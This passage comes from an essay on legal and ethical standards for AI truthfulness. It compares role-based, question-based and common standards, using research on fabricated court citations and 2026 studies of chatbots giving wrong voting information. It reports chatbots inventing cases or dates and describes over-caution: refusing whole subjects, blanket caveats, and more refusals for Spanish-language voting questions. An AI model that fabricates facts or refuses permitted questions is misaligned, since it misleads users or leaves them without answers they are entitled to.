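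A standard based on role would make the legal tool oddly cautious about films. More seriously, it would let the chatbot cite a court case to the injured passenger that is barely more likely than not to exist.

### The argument for a common standard

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as such. The test depends on what information the system had and what AI could do at the time. It does not depend on why the system made the statement or whether the statement hurt anyone.

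They leave out harm because tracing it is slow and expensive, and because some people never learn that they were deceived. They also reject a rule that a system must say only what it believes, because if training rewarded a false statement, the system could comply by coming to believe it. Someone judging the *Varghese* answer would therefore need to establish only that the case doesn't exist and that the assistant could have recognized the risk, regardless of what the passenger did with the answer.

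In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) searched European law for duties to tell the truth and found them mostly in particular sectors, such as advertising, journalism and research. Private individuals have no such general duty, and the right to free expression protects many incorrect statements.

A sector's duties transfer fairly easily to a product built for that sector. A chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care does part of a clinician's job, so its maker could reasonably have similar duties. A general chatbot does a little of many jobs, so no single sector's duties clearly apply to it. Wachter and colleagues suggest that this breadth could justify a duty, since the chatbot works in many sectors where truth is already required. They want a new legal duty for companies that provide general models, and this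 duty would also cover commercial products built on those models.

Wachter and colleagues are most concerned about "careless speech", which includes confident text with small inaccuracies that only an expert would notice. One error may do little damage, but many can build up in sources that people trust. They compare this to the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote much of it by translating English word by word, and few readers checked the result. When they asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots, it wrote English in a Scottish accent.

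If errors spread in this way, a lower standard for casual products could also harm people who never use them. A chatbot's mistake might enter an encyclopedia and later the training data of a legal tool. This is plausible, but the effect is still largely unmeasured. A person rather than a chatbot caused the original Wikipedia problem, and Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the long-term harm is hard to quantify.

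### Feasibility, over-caution and free speech

One objection to a common standard is that no model can always be right. Evans and colleagues reply that an assistant can decline to answer or say that it is unsure, which makes a mistake less serious. They would start with lenient standards, raise them as the technology improves, and penalize severe falsehoods much more heavily than minor ones.

*Truthful AI* explicitly allows a higher standard for legal information than for television recommendations. It suggests that a minimum might apply to all commercial uses, with stricter rules where mistakes do more harm. That is much easier to defend than a single threshold, but the maker of a legal tool learns very little from a minimum that suits television recommendations.

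A common standard could also be too broad. Wachter and colleagues count a factual answer as careless speech if it sounds authoritative but lacks references, leaves out important context or relies on one school of thought. They include the best way to cook a steak among requests that need facts, so their definition, read literally, would cover a good steak recipe with no sources. They accept that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as careless speech, which is a serious weakness in a rule that carries penalties.

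A chatbot's failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. A company trying to meet the broader standard might stop its chatbot from answering questions about elections.

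Companies could also protect themselves by adding caveats to everything. Evans and colleagues recognize this risk and compare such caveats to the long terms of service that customers ignore. They expect users to find constant caveats irritating and choose products with fewer. The experiment with medical questions gives this prediction some support, because first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. But those hedges also improved people's accuracy, so companies competing for users could remove useful warnings along with useless ones.

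The free-speech objection is partly about who decides what is false. Evans and colleagues point out that their rules would apply only to AI systems, not to people. The rules would also let an assistant suggest that the Earth is flat, provided it expressed doubt and added that almost every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues still worry that political interests could take over the body that judges truth and use it for censorship or propaganda.

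Even an unenforced rule can lead companies to restrict their products' output. Discussing a US order on "woke AI", The New Republic cites a warning from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, that a vague standard acts as a constant threat and leads companies to over-comply. A rule against invented court cases carries much less of this risk, because anyone, whatever their politics, can check a case against court records.

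### Why the stakes change how much evidence a claim needs

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument for letting the standard of evidence vary:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No amount of evidence completely proves a hypothesis.
3. The scientist therefore has to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
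4. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. In Rudner's examples, a scientist needs to be very confident before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but needs much less confidence to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices scientists make earlier in their research, such as how to classify an ambiguous tissue sample in a cancer study. An AI research tool makes a similar choice when it decides whether an ambiguous passage supports a claim.

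Critics objected that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to act on it. By the same reasoning, an assistant could tell everyone that *Varghese* has a 60% chance of being real. Rudner replied that reporting 60% still means accepting a hypothesis, that the probability is 60%. That is true, but a slightly wrong probability usually does less harm than a false case presented as real.

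A more practical reply for an assistant is that a brief either includes a citation or doesn't, so a product that drafts briefs needs a rule for whether 60% confidence in a citation is enough. This is consistent with some critics' view that values should affect decisions about what to do but not about what to believe. The model can assign the same 60% probability whoever asks, while the decision to show the case depends on what could go wrong.

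Rudner's examples compare two hypotheses, not two professions. The same inspector could test the drug in the morning and the buckles in the afternoon, and should demand stronger evidence about the drug. The argument from inductive risk therefore directly supports standards by question. It supports standards by role only if a product's role reliably predicts the questions people ask it.

### What a professional role adds

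Professional ethics offers another argument for standards by role. A friend who misremembers a court case over dinner has made an ordinary mistake, but a lawyer who does so in paid advice may have breached a duty, even if the listener loses the same amount of money. The lawyer has training, accepts payment and invites the client to rely on the advice. A company makes a similar offer when it advertises an assistant as a legal researcher, but not when it advertises one for witty conversation.

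The company selling the legal tool can also more easily meet a high standard. It knows roughly who its users are, can license a case database and can cover the cost of checking citations through subscriptions. Someone chatting about courtroom films gains little from a source after every sentence, and constant caveats would spoil the conversation.

Professional duties support more checking by professionals, but they don't support letting anyone else invent facts. Wachter and colleagues describe a UNESCO recommendation under which researchers must base their work on an honest search for knowledge and can lose their jobs for fabricating results. They must also avoid misleading people about their expertise when they speak publicly about subjects outside their field. That second duty suits a general chatbot. It could talk about law without citing a source for everything, but it shouldn't imply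 that it has checked a case when it hasn't.

The European Court of Human Rights takes a similar approach to journalists, expecting them to act in good faith to provide accurate and reliable information. A reporter who checks a story carefully and still gets something wrong has a defence that isn't available to one who invents a quotation.

A product takes on the professional duties of the people whose work it does only if someone writes those duties into the rules for the product. As Wachter and colleagues note, companies that sell medical AI have to show that it is safe and effective. By contrast, the maker of COMPAS, a sentencing tool used by judges, doesn't have to meet the standards of transparency and fairness that apply to the judges.

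### Whether people keep to the advertised role

A role-based standard protects people only if they take serious questions to products marketed for those questions, and many don't. In the court cases where anyone named the tool, lawyers had used GPT models about half the time, although products made for lawyers were available.

General chatbots also have a large audience. According to *AI and Elections* (2026) by States United, a group that works on elections, a Pew survey in June 2026 found that about half of US adults use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Roughly a quarter use them every day, and about four in ten use them to search for information. States United writes that Americans now ask AI how to register and where to vote, questions they once took to a librarian or an election office.

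Some people use chatbots to check claims. In a poll that Anchor Change describes, 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, said they would use it for fact-checking. That percentage doesn't apply to all voters, and the people who said this may not actually do it.

These surveys don't show what share of a chatbot's questions are serious, but even a small share can be a large number. A quarter of US adults is more than 60 million people. If 1% of them asked one serious legal question a day, chatbots would receive more than 600,000 a day. If those chatbots were classed as casual because the other 99% of users asked nothing serious, all of those legal questions would be held to the casual standard too.

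### What happened when voters' questions went to general chatbots

The 2026 US midterm elections were a useful test because a wrong date can stop someone from voting. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had the firm Dewey Digital put common questions to seven products, none of which is mainly an election guide: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The researchers copied the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they are close to what people really ask.

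Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote stated a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9% of cases, the answer could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's voting answers contained a wrong or outdated fact, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

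Gardner found that accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. That finding doesn't justify a different standard for each product, because a wrong polling date does the same damage whether it comes from Claude or ChatGPT. To meet the same standard, a less reliable product should decline more often or look the date up on an official site.

Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reports a higher figure than Gardner's 13.9%, with nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting incomplete or outdated. The two figures may measure different faults, since an incomplete answer may contain no false statement.

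Gardner argues that AI systems that can't get simple facts right shouldn't provide them. But Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it is important to consider the alternative, since most voters won't spend hours researching their options at a county office. He would prefer tools that rely on a curated and verified database, but thinks existing tools are becoming more accurate.

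For voting dates, Gardner's position seems stronger, because a chatbot can refuse to answer and still send the voter to the official page. Velez's argument is stronger for questions such as how two candidates differ on housing, because there may be no official page that answers them. The same chatbot could reasonably have different thresholds for the two kinds of question.

### When the model has to judge the stakes

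Standards by question would cover the passenger who asks an entertainment app for legal help, but only if the product can detect that the question is serious. Several models showed little improvement when researchers told them to consider the risk of each question. The wording of a question may not reveal its risk, because "What is the maximum dose of this drug?" could come from a nurse, a novelist or someone in danger, and people often don't explain why they are asking.

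The product can supply some of this missing context. Suppose a filter recognizes 80% of serious questions and wrongly flags 5% of casual ones as serious. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 questions in each of two products.

| | General chatbot | Legal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Serious questions | 200 | 6,000 |
| Serious questions flagged | 160 | 4,800 |
| Casual questions wrongly flagged | 490 | 200 |
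| Share of flags that are wrong | 75% | 4% |

Most of the questions that the same filter flags as serious in the chatbot are actually routine, but very few are in the legal tool. The filter also misses 1,200 serious questions in the legal tool, so that product would do better to treat a question as serious unless it is clearly routine. The marketed role is therefore useful evidence of how harmful a mistake might be, even under a question-based standard.

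Question-based standards might also treat people unequally. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, Innovating for the Public Good asked some of its questions in both Spanish and English. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A technical fault could have caused this gap, so the result doesn't show that the products misjudged the stakes. But if the standard depends on the question, Spanish speakers shouldn't get fewer answers to the same questions.

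Users who ask in the same language might also get different answers. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes research by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart, who said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. Some variation could be justified, because a lawyer with a case database can handle a doubtful citation better than the passenger can. But a product that guesses who is a lawyer from the way people write might give educated users more answers and everyone else more refusals.

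Letting users ask for a higher standard is one way to avoid the guessing. Evans and colleagues suggest asking an assistant whether its statement would pass a stricter test than usual, or whether an independent auditor would find it misleading. This could help a careful lawyer more than the passenger, who may not know that legal citations need checking. It also works only if the model's assessments of its own reliability are accurate.

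### How companies might respond to each standard

If duties depend on marketing, a company has to weigh the customers it would gain by calling its product a legal researcher against the extra work of meeting the higher standard for legal research. This can help buyers, because a company with a poor product has reason not to make that claim. But people already bring legal questions to popular general chatbots, and the maker of such a chatbot can keep those users and avoid the higher standard by advertising "help with everyday tasks".

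Companies can also claim expertise for a chatbot in their advertising and disclaim it in their warnings. Wachter and colleagues compared the two for several chatbots. Microsoft advertised the new Bing as "like having a research assistant", while warning users that its answers could sound convincing but be incomplete, inaccurate or inappropriate. Google presented Bard as a collaborator that would boost productivity, but also as an experiment that might give inaccurate responses. Both companies encouraged people to rely on the product while leaving them to check its answers.

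A regulator could reduce this incentive by considering how people use a product as well as how its maker advertises it. The maker probably knows how they use it, since it can analyse the questions they ask. But unless the rules required this analysis, the maker might then avoid it so that it could deny knowing.

A common standard would remove the advantage of marketing an assistant modestly, but it could encourage companies to refuse whole subjects. Nix describes Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as becoming more willing to answer questions about the midterms. A company penalized for every false answer but not for refusals would have a strong reason to have its assistant refuse those questions again, including ones it could answer well.

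Under standards by question, the company would normally decide which questions are serious. It would have a reason to classify doubtful cases as casual, because answering keeps users engaged, and outsiders would find it hard to see how it had classified them. Independent testers could decide for themselves how serious each question is and give the same questions to every product. They would have to keep some questions secret, or companies could tune their products to the test.

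Sandra Wachter told the University of Oxford (2024) that companies currently have incentives to reduce their liability and increase profits instead of making the technology more truthful. Wachter and colleagues propose, among other measures, requiring companies to disclose their models' limitations and build fact-checking and confidence scores into the output. Disclosure would make all three standards easier to enforce. Confidence scores are useful only if they are well calibrated.

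### A common ban with adjustable settings

A mixed approach would ban fabrication in every product but let the confidence threshold, hedges and sources vary. The table shows how it might work, again with illustrative thresholds.

| Setting | Chatbot, film trivia | Chatbot, a case for court | Legal tool, a case for court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting an invented specific as real | Banned | Banned | Banned |
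| Confidence needed | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Hedge | "I think" is enough | A statement of whether the product looked the case up | A warning about any doubt over what the court decided |
| Source | None | A link to the case | The exact passage and whether the case is still good law |

The confidence needed to answer depends on the question, so the chatbot and the legal tool have the same threshold for a question about a court case. The legal tool should meet that threshold more often because it can search a database. The product's role also affects how much proof the user can expect to see.

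Fabrication is a good candidate for a ban in every role because the ban would take little away from casual conversation. A chatbot that isn't sure of a case's name can discuss airline liability without naming the case. Fiction would still be allowed because nobody offers it as true. Evans and colleagues would allow a story if the assistant first makes clear that it is fiction, though that notice wouldn't normally cover a false statement made a week later.

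The ban couldn't penalize every fabrication, since even a careful product will sometimes produce one. The negligence test from *Truthful AI* offers a workable limit. A legal tool that showed *Varghese* without searching its own database would clearly fail the test. A chatbot with no search feature would fail if it named the case despite low confidence. *Truthful AI* would place responsibility on whoever mainly caused the failure, which might be the developer that trained the model to guess or the operator that told it never to admit doubt.

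The ban on fabrication is harder to apply to figures than to cases and papers. If an assistant says that 127 species died out, the number might be invented, misread from a real source or correctly copied from a different study. Only the first is a fabrication, but the user sees the same confident sentence each time. For figures, the ban would therefore have to be combined with the adjustable settings, which could require a source for any number that someone might act on.

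The ban also wouldn't catch every mistake that could stop people from voting. A chatbot that repeats the registration deadline from the previous election hasn't invented anything, because that date was once correct, but a voter who relies on it can still miss the new deadline.
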